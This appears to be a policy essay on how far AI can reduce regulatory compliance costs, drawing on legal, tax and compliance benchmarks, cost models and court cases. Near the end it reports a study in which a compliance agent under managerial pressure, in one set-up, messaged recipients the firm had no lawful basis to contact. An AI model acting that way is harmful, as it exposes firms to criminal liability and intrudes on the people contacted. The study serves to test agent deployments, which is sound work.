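In *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) tested judgment alone, without the search. They had a language model write 120 extracts from technical documents about fictional AI systems, for uses such as credit scoring and exam supervision. Ten models read each extract with one article of the EU's AI Act and rated the likelihood of compliance from 1 to 5. Three people with legal training also rated each extract.

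Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, coming within one point of the experts' median rating on 113 of the 120 extracts. That is impressive, though one point can separate a likely pass from an open question. OpenAI's o3 mini was too lenient, rating higher than the experts in 54% of cases and lower in under 2%. Leniency is the more dangerous error for regulation because a firm has little reason to question an answer that clears it. Every model in the test dates from 2025 or earlier.

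Real cases seem to be harder. *Code-as-Auditor* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, 2026) tested translating three laws into code. GPT-5 turned each article into three parts: when it applies, what it requires and how it affects other articles. The last part handles exceptions and cross-references. A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, then answered factual questions about each case with "true", "false" or "no information", and the program used those answers to work out which articles the firm had broken.

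The table compares this method with asking the small model directly. The F1 score runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a system finds most violations without raising many false alarms.

| Law | Cross-references per article | F1, direct answer | F1, code translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 0.61 | 46.0 | 90.7 |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | 0.80 | 43.5 | 61.2 |
| South Korean data protection law | 1.12 | 29.4 | 55.3 |

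Code translation did better on all three laws, but accuracy fell sharply as the laws became more complex. The cases also differed from law to law, so complexity may not explain the whole drop. The South Korean test used 406 real decisions by the country's privacy regulator. The system found 80% of the violations, but its F1 score implies that nearly six in ten of its alarms were false. A regulator could use such a system to decide which firms to look at first, but not to issue fines.

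Code translation helps a strong model much less. On a US telemarketing rule, GPT-5 alone answered 90.7% of questions correctly, and Kim and colleagues' system answered 92.0% correctly. The gains in the table are large partly because the small model was weak.

Firms also have to produce documents, and the way a rule is written affects how well AI can do this. In *From Regulation to Implementation*, Bücheler, Watson and Richards (2026) had five models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three small open models) write 800 compliance documents. Half were EU battery passports, digital records of what a battery contains that follow a fixed template. The other half were data protection impact assessments, which GDPR requires for risky uses of personal data but describes only in general terms.

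The battery passports nearly always contained the required information, but only 63% matched the basic file format, and 13 of 400 (3.2%) passed every technical check. Longer instructions didn't help. When the prompt included the text of the regulation, 98% of files matched the format, but when it included annotated rules and a full template, only 5% did.

The 3.2% figure is less bad than it looks, because the study scored each model's first attempt. Software detects such faults automatically, so a firm could send the error messages back to the model and ask for a corrected file.

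The impact assessments were inconsistent, which is a harder problem to fix. Given the same prompt, the same model produced documents with different contents, often leaving out the risks that would remain or how long the firm would keep the data. When Bücheler and colleagues spelled out the vague requirement as 21 items to include, Claude Sonnet 4.6's consistency score rose from 0.51 to 0.77 out of 1.

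### Tax returns

Tax is the best area for measuring progress because each return has a correct answer. In July 2025, *TaxCalcBench* (2025) found that the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed only about a third of simplified US returns correctly. Many errors were small. For example, models often calculated the tax from percentage brackets instead of the official lookup table, which gives a slightly different figure.

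In *Law and Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) tested much newer models on returns for tax year 2025. They also had the models write programs. For each box on a tax form, the model wrote a short function based on the official instructions. The researchers ran the functions on example returns from existing tax software and asked the model to rewrite any function that gave a wrong figure. They then stopped changing the program and tested it on returns that accountants had prepared and the model had never seen. The finished program covered 26 forms and ran to more than 10,000 lines.

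The table gives the share of returns that were entirely correct. In "general repair", the model revised its program after seeing the results of running it. In "box-by-box repair", it rewrote only the functions that had gone wrong.

| Model | Direct answer | With web search | Program, first attempt | After general repair | After box-by-box repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 38% | 66% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
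| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40% | 64% | 52.5% | 95% | 85% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40% | 48% | 55% | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 6% | – | 62.5% | 95% | 85% |
| GPT-5.5 (medium effort) | – | – | 17.5% | 37.5% | 95% |

Direct answers have hardly improved on the 2025 result, although the tax year and some of the law are different. Web search helped a great deal, which suggests that many errors came from missing or outdated information. The biggest improvement was in writing programs, where GPT-5.5's first attempt got 17.5% of returns right and GPT-6's got 95%. Much of the older evidence on code translation is therefore probably too pessimistic.

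There are reasons for some caution about the perfect score. Han and colleagues describe a test set of 51 returns, but the reported percentages are consistent with about 50 returns for direct answers and 40 for programs. A program that got one return in twenty wrong would still have about a 13% chance of getting all 40 right. Tax forms are also unusually easy to translate into programs, because the tax authority has already interpreted the statute and broken it into steps that ordinary taxpayers can follow. Most regulation has neither such a form nor a set of worked examples to test a program against.

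Statutes are a harder test. SARA, a dataset from 2020, has 276 yes-or-no questions and 100 calculations based on extracts from US tax law. By 2025 the best models were answering over 90% of the yes-or-no questions correctly. *Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) changed the numbers in the cases and in the law itself to test whether models had seen the published answers in training. It found that memorisation had inflated the earlier scores. Systems that translated the facts into code and ran them through a coded version of the statute handled the changes better. Memorisation is a problem for regulation because rules keep changing, and a model may apply last year's threshold without indicating any uncertainty.

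### How small errors add up

A firm usually has to get every provision right, and that becomes harder as the rulebook grows. Suppose an AI system applies each provision correctly 99% of the time. Suppose also that its errors are independent, so that a mistake on one provision makes a mistake on another no more likely. The chance of getting all *n* provisions right is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times:

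| Accuracy per provision | 10 provisions | 100 provisions | 1,000 provisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | less than 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

If a rulebook becomes ten times as long, the AI's error rate on each provision must fall to about a tenth for a firm to have the same chance of full compliance. In the regulator's example, moving from 10 provisions to 100 with the same error rate would cut that chance from 90% to 37%.

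Assuming that errors are independent isn't realistic, though, because provisions share definitions, and one misreading can make many answers wrong. Suppose 100 provisions depend on five definitions, 20 on each, and the AI has a 1% chance of misreading each definition. It still makes one error per 100 provisions on average. But the chance of a perfect result is now 95%, and in the other 5% of cases the AI gets at least 20 provisions wrong.

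The tax results show this bunching. Working directly, GPT-6 filled in 83% of boxes correctly and completed 38% of returns without error. If its errors had been independent, a return with ten boxes would have been entirely correct only 16% of the time, and real returns have many more boxes. Bunching makes a perfect result more likely, but it also makes failures larger, and a thousand firms that use the same model may all make the same mistake.

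A second model can catch some errors. If it catches nine in ten, accuracy rises from 99% to 99.9%, and the chance of getting 100 provisions all right rises from 37% to 90%. But models learn from much the same text and may make the same mistakes. If the checker misses half of the errors for this reason and catches nine in ten of the rest, the chance of getting all 100 right is only 58%. False alarms also take up reviewers' time. A checker that wrongly questions 5% of correct answers would send a person about six provisions out of every 100, and roughly one of those would contain an error.

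Asking a model to check its own work repeatedly can make the work worse. In Kim and colleagues' system, GPT-5 reviewed and rewrote its code for up to ten rounds. Without any review the code didn't run, but at 14 rounds the F1 score on the South Korean law was 16 points lower. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the review confirms only that the code is well formed, not that it keeps the meaning of the law. The tax programs improved because the researchers compared them with correct returns, which is much stronger evidence than another model's review.

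Another approach is to let the system decline to answer. In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025), GPT-5 got 76% of tax calculations exactly right and 24% wrong when it answered directly. The researchers then had it translate the facts into code, ran that code with human-written rules and rejected any that failed their checks. Wrong answers fell to 2%, but right answers fell to 50%, according to the summary by Kordjamshidi and colleagues. The other 48% would go to a person. That is far from full automation, but it could be worthwhile for a firm facing large penalties.

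The amount of work left for people depends heavily on the model. In the same study, with the same human-written rules and checks, OpenAI's o3 got 68% of the calculations right and 7% wrong. DeepSeek-R1 got 19% right and 2% wrong, which left 79% for a person. Both models date from 2025. Firms need such checks because a model's tone gives little warning of a mistake. Deußer and colleagues note that a language model working from memory can confidently invent provisions or leave out binding conditions.

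Human review is the most obvious safeguard, and the work it takes depends on the method. Retrieval requires someone to check each answer for each firm, whereas code translation lets experts check once a program that every firm can reuse. Each firm must still make sure it has entered the right facts.

### When the law has no clear answer

Better models should keep reducing missed passages, mistranslations and malformed files, because someone can establish the correct result. They can't reduce errors in the same way on questions where lawyers disagree about what the correct result is.

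The experts in Marino and colleagues' test often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.651 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. For one credit-scoring system, two experts gave the highest rating for compliance and the third gave the lowest. Two raters, one unusually strict and one unusually lenient, caused some of the disagreement, and without them the figure rises to 0.786. The AI Act is also new. At the time of the test, no court had interpreted it and the technical standards were unfinished, so some of the disagreement should fade. Until then, a model that matched one expert perfectly would often contradict another.

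Some uncertainty comes from unwritten practice. The analysts in Roman and colleagues' study passed a company if its cloud provider met a security requirement on its behalf. The models failed such companies until the researchers gave them examples of how the analysts decided. Regulators could remove this kind of uncertainty by writing the practice down.

Other terms are vague on purpose. South Korean law requires firms to tell people about a data breach "without delay". In one case, a firm sent notices soon after it received the results of an investigation, but the police had told it about the breach four months earlier. A programmer can work out from the law when the notice period starts, but "without delay" doesn't specify a number of days. Choosing a number would make the rule easy to automate, but it would also be a policy decision.

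Some laws contain contradictory commands that neither a person nor an AI could follow. Chaudhri and colleagues mention a Utah provision that the state's Supreme Court found "entirely inoperable" for this reason. AI may help find such faults before they reach a court. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) describes using GPT-4o and GPT-5 to help translate parts of the US tax code into logical rules. Running these rules exposed inconsistencies more reliably than asking the models to spot them.

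AI so far seems to handle precise requirements more reliably than vague ones, which gives lawmakers a new reason to prefer rules to standards. But a firm can meet a precise requirement without serving its purpose. For example, it can fill in all 21 items of an impact assessment while thinking very little about the people whose data it holds.

### Publishing rules that computers can run

Each firm or software company now has to make its own translation of the law. If the regulator published one, checking would cost much less in total. At $150 a provision, the regulator would spend $15,000 to check 100 provisions once, while 1,000 firms each checking the same provisions would spend $15 million between them.

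Chaudhri and colleagues propose that agencies publish a structured version of their regulations beside the ordinary text, starting with the most important regulations, and maintain these versions using shared standards. The ordinary text would remain legally binding. OECD's *Consultation on the digital provision of law* (2026) describes a similar system, in which the coded version covers conditions, exceptions, time limits and the points where an official has discretion. US banking regulations fill thousands of pages, and Hsu (2026), in *Policy as code*, points out that agencies still publish every change as a PDF.

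Chaudhri and colleagues think full automation works only for rules that need neither human interpretation nor outside measurements, such as checking customers against a sanctions list or reporting payments above a threshold. For other rules, a structured text could still help readers find the duties, exceptions and definitions that apply to them. *Computing can help fix red tape*, a post by a co-author of a related article in Communications of the ACM, also supports coded versions of rules but argues that people should decide what the rules are.

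The idea of writing law as code is much older than language models. In 1986, researchers at Imperial College London published part of the British Nationality Act as logical rules. Few public collections of reusable coded rules exist even now, partly because of the cost. The US tax authority's Direct File, a free online service for filing returns, took more than two years and $16 million to build, according to Han and colleagues. Their results suggest that AI could now do much of the translation into code far more cheaply. The company Symbium has succeeded with a narrower task, coding parts of California's permit rules to automate approvals for home solar panels.

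The British Crown dependency of Jersey took a more modest approach. Its Legislative Drafting Office wanted tools that drafters could use without learning to code, and the office's *Computer-Readable Legislation Project* (2026) reports the results. One tool turns an if-then version of a draft provision into a clickable map. The drafter marks each condition as met or not met and sees whether the provision applies, which helps to catch mistakes before the draft becomes law. But the public version runs on an open website, so drafters can't use it for confidential bills.

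Drafters already use a second tool, which shows the definition of a term when the reader selects it. The office also found that chatbots were unreliable on their own for working out how a law applies, and that they struggled with definitions and cross-references. The same weaknesses appear in the retrieval tests.

Some of the benefits needed no new technology. Thinking about how a computer would read a provision led the office to write better guidance for drafters, such as advice to check what happens if someone doesn't meet a condition. Trying to train an AI system to identify criminal offences in existing laws also revealed poor drafting habits, which the office corrected.

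Jersey's Legislative Drafting Office chose to focus on new laws rather than the whole statute book, and on helping people understand the law rather than automating decisions. The pilot is therefore better evidence that coding laws can improve drafting than that it can lower firms' costs. The pilot's dedicated funding ended in mid-2025, and the office now continues the work with volunteers' help. That is a fragile arrangement for something firms might rely on, because someone has to update coded law whenever the legislature amends the text.

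## How much compliance work can AI take over?

Besides reading the rulebook, compliance staff collect records from the rest of the firm, write reports, train colleagues, answer the regulator's letters and show that their answers are true. Some legal scholars expect AI to bring the cost of all this work close to zero, while others think much of the cost will remain.

In controlled trials, people using AI have typically finished legal and office documents in a fifth to a third less time. Full automation could save much more. But even if AI did 60% of a firm's compliance work at a tenth of the old price, the firm's compliance bill would fall by only about half. In the regulator's example, that is too little to make the longer rulebook worthwhile.

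### Ohm's case for near-zero costs

In *Toward Compliance Zero*, Paul Ohm (2025), a law professor at Georgetown University, predicts that AI will make compliance so cheap that most regulations should count as imposing no compliance burden. Ohm uses "compliance burden" to mean the work of finding out what a law requires and showing that the firm has done it. This includes routine paperwork and harder tasks that used to need human judgement.

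Ohm's prediction covers only administrative costs, not the cost of the changes that the law is meant to bring about. If a legislature bans facial recognition, for example, the prediction excludes what police departments must spend to dismantle their systems and find other ways to investigate. Nuclear-grade concrete will also cost as much as before, even if the prediction comes true.

Ohm argues that most compliance work is fairly simple legal work. US law schools teach it in one-year degrees, often online, to students who don't plan to practise law. So if AI can do much of what lawyers do, Ohm reasons, it should be able to do compliance work even more easily. That is reasonable for tasks that depend on knowing the law. But a compliance officer also has to know things about the firm that a short degree doesn't teach, such as which department keeps which records and whose figures need checking.

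Ohm goes through the duties in the EU's AI Act as an example. Many of them apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those that score people for credit. The table summarises the main duties. Ohm acknowledges the limits in the first and last rows, and the other limits follow from the nature of the task.

| Duty | What AI can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the Act, which is as long as a novel | Summarise it in seconds | Vague or contradictory provisions |
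| Document how the system works and how the firm built it | Write the documents from the firm's records | Keeping the records in the first place |
| Check training data for gaps and bias | Analyse large datasets | Finding better data |
| Teach staff about AI | Make written and video courses | The hours staff spend on them |
| Protect the system from attack | Find and repair faulty code | Expert work on harder threats |

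Ohm concludes that AI can "partially or entirely" automate every duty in the Act that critics call burdensome. Partial automation can save much less work than full automation. If AI writes 95% of a report and an expert must supply the rest, the expert may have to read the whole report first.

Firms haven't tested the survey's findings in practice, because the high-risk duties don't apply yet. Under a provisional agreement of May 2026, those duties start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to Reed Smith's *IT Data Protection Update Germany 1/2026* (2026).

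Ohm also argues that if AI makes too many mistakes for this work, its developers need stricter regulation, because those mistakes will cause harm elsewhere too. That may be a good reason to regulate AI companies, but a bank or a battery maker would still have to pay people to do its compliance work.

### The LAION ruling

Ohm's legal evidence comes from a German copyright case. LAION, a non-profit, built a free dataset of 5.85 billion links to online images, each with a description. Developers use the dataset to train image generators. LAION downloaded the images to check that the descriptions were accurate. One, which it downloaded in 2021, was by the photographer Robert Kneschke, who sued.

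German law, following an EU directive, allows people to copy works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of digital material to find information such as patterns. Copyright holders can opt out, but for online works the opt-out must be "machine-readable". The stock photo agency that displayed Kneschke's picture had written its opt-out in ordinary English, banning access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like".

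The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the claim in September 2024 because a separate exception for scientific research covered LAION. The court also suggested that the agency's terms could count as machine-readable, since language models can now understand ordinary text, but it didn't need this point to decide the case. Ohm nonetheless presents the suggestion as the court's ruling and as a sign that judges will expect firms to use AI to comply with the law.

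The appeal court took a different view in December 2025, three months after Ohm's essay appeared. LAION won again, this time under the general exception as well as the one for research. CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), a translated court press release, explains that Kneschke had not shown that machines could read an opt-out in ordinary language in the second half of 2021. The appeal court required software that could both capture the text and interpret it well enough to skip the protected content automatically.

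Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* points out that this tells us little about opt-outs in 2025, because the court considered only the technology available when LAION made the copy. Ohm can no longer rely on the first court's remark, but the idea behind it still holds: what counts as machine-readable changes as machines get better at reading.

Other European courts have disagreed with one another. An Amsterdam court held in 2024 that automated systems must be able to detect and process an opt-out in practice, but in October 2025 a Danish court accepted a ban in a website's published data policy. Germany's Federal Court of Justice is due to announce its decision on 17 December 2026, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026). That may not settle the dispute, since Preiss (2026) reported in *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* that the court was poised to refer the case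 to the EU's top court.

If courts come to accept opt-outs written in ordinary language, a company that collects images will have to run a language model over the terms of every website it visits. Each check may cost very little, but the company had no such duty before language models existed. AI would make this new duty practical, which would protect photographers but raise the company's compliance costs rather than lower them.

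### What stays with people

O'Keefe and Frazier share much of Ohm's optimism but expect larger costs to remain. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a compliance cost, since they include the cost of redesigning a product and Ohm doesn't. They also think there are more tasks that AI can't take over.

They assume that AI agents can do only what a person could do on a computer. Even so, agents could track changes in the law, turn new requirements into internal procedures, file reports, design staff training and write to regulators. At an AI company, they could also run safety tests and do much of the *red-teaming*, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

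Besides physical work, agents can't do work that by definition needs a person, such as red-teaming in which people have to think up the attacks. AI also can't shorten a waiting period. For example, O'Keefe and Frazier imagine a rule that bars developers for six months from distributing the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of their most advanced models.

Ohm adds rules that require people to deal with one another, such as review by a company's board or consultation with the public. AI could prepare the board's papers, but the rule exists so that directors think about the risk. A firm that also had AI write the directors' questions would save money but defeat the purpose of the review.

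A less obvious part of the work is getting the facts to the AI. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) sets out what software would need in order to check an AI system against the law continuously. It would need all the relevant information, kept up to date and verifiable, which for the AI Act includes the system's intended use, accuracy, training data and human oversight arrangements. If a fact is missing, the software may clear a system that breaks the law. Verification is especially hard when a supplier won't let anyone see its data, and Marino and Lane describe this as an open problem.

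They nevertheless think AI companies will inevitably need to automate compliance, even if doing so saves them nothing. Some AI systems contain dozens of models and change constantly, so a manual review may be out of date by the time it is finished.

The same difficulty arises in older industries. AI can write a dairy's hygiene report in seconds, but the report is accurate only if the thermometers in the cold store work and someone checks them.

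### Duplicated and conflicting rules

AI could save a good deal of work where several regulators ask for much the same thing. R Street Institute's *Navigating the Complexities of U.S. Cybersecurity Regulation Harmonization* describes the overlapping and often inconsistent cybersecurity rules that US companies face from federal, state and local government. In 2023 the White House asked for ideas on how to align them.

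Healey and Pearl (2026), in *AI Can (Mostly) Solve Cyber Regulatory Harmonization and Efficiency*, think AI has made harmonizing cybersecurity rules less urgent. They use the term "harmonization tax" for the cost of rules that are duplicative, conflicting, misaligned, overly detailed or burdensome (DC-MOB). They expect AI to remove much of this cost, especially for duplicative and burdensome rules, and think firms can get most of the benefit without the most advanced agents. They still want better rules, because security teams have little time for paperwork when attackers also have AI.

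AI could reduce duplicated compliance work. If five regulators ask a hospital about its data backups in five different formats, the staff can gather the facts once and AI can write all five reports.

Conflicting rules are harder for AI to handle than duplicate ones. Suppose one regulator tells the hospital to delete its access logs after 90 days and another tells it to keep them for a year. AI can spot the conflict and draft a letter about it, but the hospital can't obey both rules until one regulator gives way. Large firms may also stop complaining about duplicate rules once complying with them costs little. Regulators would then have less reason to remove the duplicates, and firms without good AI tools would go on paying to comply with them.

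### What trials have measured

Most of the controlled evidence concerns legal or office work in general. In a 2024 trial by Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 59 law students drafted documents such as a contract and a section of an employee handbook. They took 22% less time on average with GPT-4, and the quality of their work changed little, according to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025).

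How much AI helps can depend heavily on how it presents its work. Nielsen and colleagues gave 206 law students legal complaints to read. Students who saw key passages highlighted by AI finished 30% faster with no measured loss of quality, but AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. One likely reason is that readers can check a highlight at a glance but have to go back to the original to check a summary.

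*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), which describes both of those trials, also reports a newer one that is closer to compliance work. Participants reviewed debt collection cases in which a creditor wanted a judgment against someone who had not responded to the lawsuit. They were faster and more accurate with a purpose-built AI tool. An earlier study by Tan and colleagues tested a real compliance task, checking whether a dataset's licence allows a particular use. It found large time savings, but only four lawyers took part and it did not measure whether their accuracy changed.

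The benefit also depends on the task, and compliance departments work with both documents and data. In a field experiment reported in *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025), people using AI improved their time on a document task by 34% and the quality of their work by 17%. On a data task, they were no faster and their quality scores were 12% lower.

Most of these trials used models that are well out of date, and all measured people working with AI rather than AI working alone, so they probably understate what current agents can save on a single task.

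AI can save a lot of time on one task without saving much time on the whole job. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) cites a study of eleven occupations in Denmark in 2024, in which users of AI chatbots reported saving only about 2.8% of their working hours. It also cites a study in which regular AI users spent 31% less time on email each week but no less time in meetings. Other self-reports can look much better. According to *Make It Sound Like a Lawyer Wrote It* (2026), 90% of legal aid workers who were given AI tools for a month reported being more productive, but that figure doesn't measure how much time they saved.

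The most dramatic figures are forecasts. *Agentic AI for Financial Crime Compliance* (2025) describes a prototype that sorts through alerts about suspicious transactions, assembles the evidence and drafts a report in under a minute, compared with about two hours for an analyst. The paper projects that the system could cut the work by more than 98%, replacing over 900,000 hours a year (about 480 full-time staff) with six to eight people and $600 of computing.

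The paper calls these estimates illustrative and says they need testing in the field. The doubtful one is the size of the team. At two hours per alert, 900,000 hours a year is 450,000 alerts, so eight people would have about two minutes to check each one. The computing is almost free, but the saving depends on whether two minutes is enough.

Companies' own announcements are even less informative about savings. Ohm cites reports that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments, but that is a target for the number of assessments, not a measured fall in cost. Norm Ai, which sells AI agents for compliance, raised money in July 2026 at a valuation of $1.2 billion, and an affiliated law firm charges for results, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). Investors evidently expect large savings, but to show that firms are achieving them, a company would have to publish its compliance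 spending before and after adopting AI, along with its error rates.

### From single tasks to a whole budget

How much a firm saves overall depends on three quantities:

- *a* is the share of the compliance budget that goes on tasks AI can take over.
- *s* is the saving on those tasks.
- *r* is the cost of human review, as a share of the old budget.

The total falls by *a* × *s* − *r*.

If a firm spends $1 million a year on compliance and AI can do 60% of the work for 90% less, the cost of that work falls from $600,000 to $60,000. The other $400,000 stays the same, so the total falls by 54% to $460,000. If the firm also spends $100,000 on people to check the AI's work, the total is $560,000, which is 44% less than before.

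| Scenario | *a* | *s* | *r* | Fall in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI helps staff, with savings like those in the trials | 60% | 30% | 0% | 18% |
| AI does the work, with no review | 60% | 90% | 0% | 54% |
| AI does the work, with review | 60% | 90% | 10% | 44% |
| AI does nearly everything, with review | 90% | 98% | 10% | 78% |

Cheaper AI would make little difference. If it were free, costs in the second scenario would fall by 60% instead of 54%, because most of the remaining cost is for work that AI can't do. Ohm's dispute with O'Keefe and Frazier is therefore mostly about the size of *a*, which nobody has measured well.

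In the regulator's example, each provision cost a firm $500 to read and apply, and the longer rulebook became worthwhile below about $178. A 54% fall would bring the cost to $230 and a 44% fall to $280, both still too high to justify the longer rulebook. If AI cut the cost of the work it took over by 90%, it would have to take over about 72% of the work to reach $178, or 83% if the firm also paid for review. That may well be possible for tax filing or sanctions checks, but it looks much less likely for rules that depend on inspections, meetings or laboratory tests.

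Lawmakers can raise *a* by writing rules that suit automated compliance. O'Keefe and Frazier recommend favouring AI policies of this kind. But lawmakers might choose duties because a computer can check them, even when duties that are harder to check would prevent more harm.

The savings also look smaller next to a firm's other costs. In Trebbi and Zhang's estimate, the average US firm spent 1.34% of its wage bill on regulatory tasks, so cutting that by 44% would save about 0.6% of the wage bill.

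### Delaying a law until compliance is cheap

O'Keefe and Frazier would rather not depend on a forecast that AI will make compliance cheap. If a legislature passes a detailed law now because it expects this, firms pay the full cost until the tools arrive. Such expectations are sometimes right. The Clean Power Plan, an Obama-era rule on emissions from power stations, turned out to be much cheaper to comply with than officials had first estimated, largely because renewable energy became cheaper.

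One proposal is an *automatability trigger*, a clause that brings a regulation into force only once AI can perform the required compliance tasks cheaply and accurately. The proposal's example is an imaginary law against exporting the weights of dangerous AI models without permission. The law would cover a model that took more than $10 million of computing to train and that, compared with having only the internet, either raised an untrained person's chance of engineering a pathogen by 50% or halved the cost of doing so.

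Human experts do most such testing by hand, which a large company can afford and a small one may not. Under the sample clause, the law would take effect one month after the US Secretary of Commerce finds an automated test that meets these conditions:

- It wrongly flags at most 1% of the models that the law doesn't cover and misses at most 1% of those that it does.
- Every regulated firm can use it on fair terms, for at most $10,000 per evaluation.
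- It produces a summary that a person can easily interpret and review.

O'Keefe and Frazier's figures are only illustrative, but they show how hard the drafting would be. Suppose developers submit 1,000 models and ten are dangerous. A test that just meets the standard would catch nearly all ten, but it would also flag about ten of the 990 harmless ones. About half of the flagged models would be harmless, and their developers would need experts to clear them.

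It would also be hard to prove that the test misses no more than 1% of dangerous models. To be 95% confident of that, the Secretary would need to try it on about 300 models already known to be dangerous and have it miss none. It is hard to see where 300 such models would come from.

The price limit applies to each evaluation, so a firm that tests 50 versions of a model could still pay $500,000. The limit also leaves out the business a firm loses if its model fails. O'Keefe and Frazier concede that it is hard to measure how much AI could reduce costs, and even harder to predict how much firms will actually save.

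The trigger does have an advantage over exempting small companies, because it is meant to limit the cost for every company that must comply. Exemptions are the usual way to spare small companies, but they only limit who must comply. California's SB 53, for example, defines the "frontier models" it regulates as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The trigger would also give anyone who builds the tool a market. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that governments could strengthen that incentive with advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product that doesn't exist yet.

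But the companies best able to build the test may be the ones the law would regulate. They have a reason not to build it, because they stay unregulated as long as no test exists. Governments might have to pay someone else to build it.

The more serious risk is that the law takes effect too late. Models that help people make pathogens could appear years before a test that meets the standard. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge this risk and think the choice depends on whether policymakers are more worried about acting too soon or too late. A legislature could set a date by which the law takes effect even without such a test, but firms would then lose the guarantee of low costs.

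Automatability triggers therefore seem better suited to reporting duties, where a few years' delay does limited harm, than to the biological weapons example. O'Keefe and Frazier themselves point out another problem with that example, which is that someone who wanted to build a dangerous model could use the test's results to train it.

### Approved tools as evidence of compliance

Once a regulator can identify reliable tools, the law could also reward firms for using them. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest several ways. Regulators could inspect those firms less often. Courts could assume that such a firm complied unless someone proves otherwise (a rebuttable presumption). Or a statute could treat proper use of the tool as conclusive evidence of reasonable care, which would rule out negligence suits.

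This would reduce the firm's review costs. If the firm can safely rely on the tool, it may not need to spend $100,000 a year on people to check the results, and its saving would rise back from 44% to 54%. But the tool would still make mistakes, and other people would bear more of the burden. Under a rebuttable presumption, the regulator would have to find the errors. If the evidence were conclusive, someone the firm had injured could not win damages for negligence.

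A firm could also game the tool by leaving out awkward facts, or by rewording its description until the tool approves. If the tool wrongly clears a firm 1% of the time, and each rewording is an independent attempt, a firm that tries 100 times has a 63% chance of being cleared at least once. O'Keefe and Frazier would deny protection to any firm that misled or manipulated the tool. To enforce that, the regulator would need a record of every attempt.

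They also want several competing suppliers, because a single approved supplier could charge high prices. But with several to choose from, firms could look for the most lenient tool. A regulator could discourage this by testing every approved tool on the same cases and withdrawing approval from any that cleared too many violations.

### Do small firms gain most?

Ohm expects cheap AI-based consultancies to cut compliance costs to nearly zero for small businesses and start-ups as well as large companies. The $600 computing bill in the financial crime forecast suggests that the cost of running the AI needn't be a barrier. But a supplier also has to keep the tool up to date with the rules, connect it to each customer's records and answer questions, and those costs don't shrink in proportion to the customer's size.

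Suppose a tool costs $12,000 a year for a firm of any size, does 60% of the compliance work and requires review that costs a tenth of the firm's old compliance budget. A firm that used to spend $20,000 would now pay $12,000 for the tool, $2,000 for review and $8,000 for the remaining work, a total of $22,000, so it would be better off without the tool. A firm that used to spend $2 million would pay $1,012,000 and save almost half. Charging by use would help the small firm, and O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that governments could subsidise the tool.

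Small firms are also less able to catch mistakes. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) describes a Hong Kong asset manager with 38 staff that has the same legal duties as a global bank but employs a compliance consultant only two days a month. The study tested an AI agent in a simulated small wealth management business, where the agent had to prepare a routine message to clients under the kind of pressure a manager might apply.

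The agent refused six requests in a row to add more recipients when its configuration stated the purpose of the task. In another set-up, 94% of the recipients were people the firm had no lawful basis to contact. Contacting them is an offence with a maximum sentence of three years in prison. The study concludes that the way a firm deploys an agent matters more than how capable the model is. A global bank can pay specialists to set up and test its agents, but a firm with a part-time consultant may not know that its configuration is wrong.

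A legal presumption for approved tools could therefore help small firms most, since they can least afford their own checks. Mid-sized firms may benefit most from the tools themselves. They spend the largest share of wages on compliance, so they have enough work to justify a subscription, but they lack the specialist departments of the largest companies.

AI would save many of the smallest firms little because the law already exempts them. They could end up worse off if lawmakers decide that AI has made the exemptions unnecessary. A firm that pays nothing for compliance today would then have to buy a tool, check its output and take responsibility for its mistakes.

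## What can regulators do with AI that they could not do before?

AI lets a small team of regulators search an entire legal code for every provision of one kind, which used to be too laborious. It can also draft notices and sort public comments in minutes. But officials still decide which rules to keep, defend those decisions in court and bring cases against firms. There is little evidence that AI has sped up that work.

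In most of the best-documented projects, governments have used AI to remove requirements.

### Searching a whole code

In 2020, two years before ChatGPT appeared, the office of Ohio's Lieutenant Governor Jon Husted began using RegExplorer, a tool from the consultancy Deloitte, to find outdated and duplicate sections in the state's regulations. According to Axios' *Ohio uses AI to eliminate unnecessary words in state administrative code* (2024), the state had removed 2.2 million words by the end of 2023. That was about one-eighth of the code, which Husted put at about 17.4 million words. Statehouse News Bureau's *Artificial intelligence axing outdated terms in Ohio regulatory code* (2024) reports that the targets included references to telegraphs and cassette tapes.

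The number of deleted words is a poor measure of what businesses save. Deleting a rule about telegrams saves nothing for a firm that never sends them. Ohio had also told agencies to cut their regulatory restrictions by 30% by June 2025, and it identified restrictions by words such as "shall" and "must". The Buckeye Institute's *Making the Grade* (2024) praises the programme overall but reports that some agencies removed such words without meaningfully reducing the burden. Legislators responded with a clause in House Bill 96. According to the Ohio Legislative Service Commission's summary, the clause barred agencies that had missed the target from counting the replacement or removal of "shall" as a reduction.

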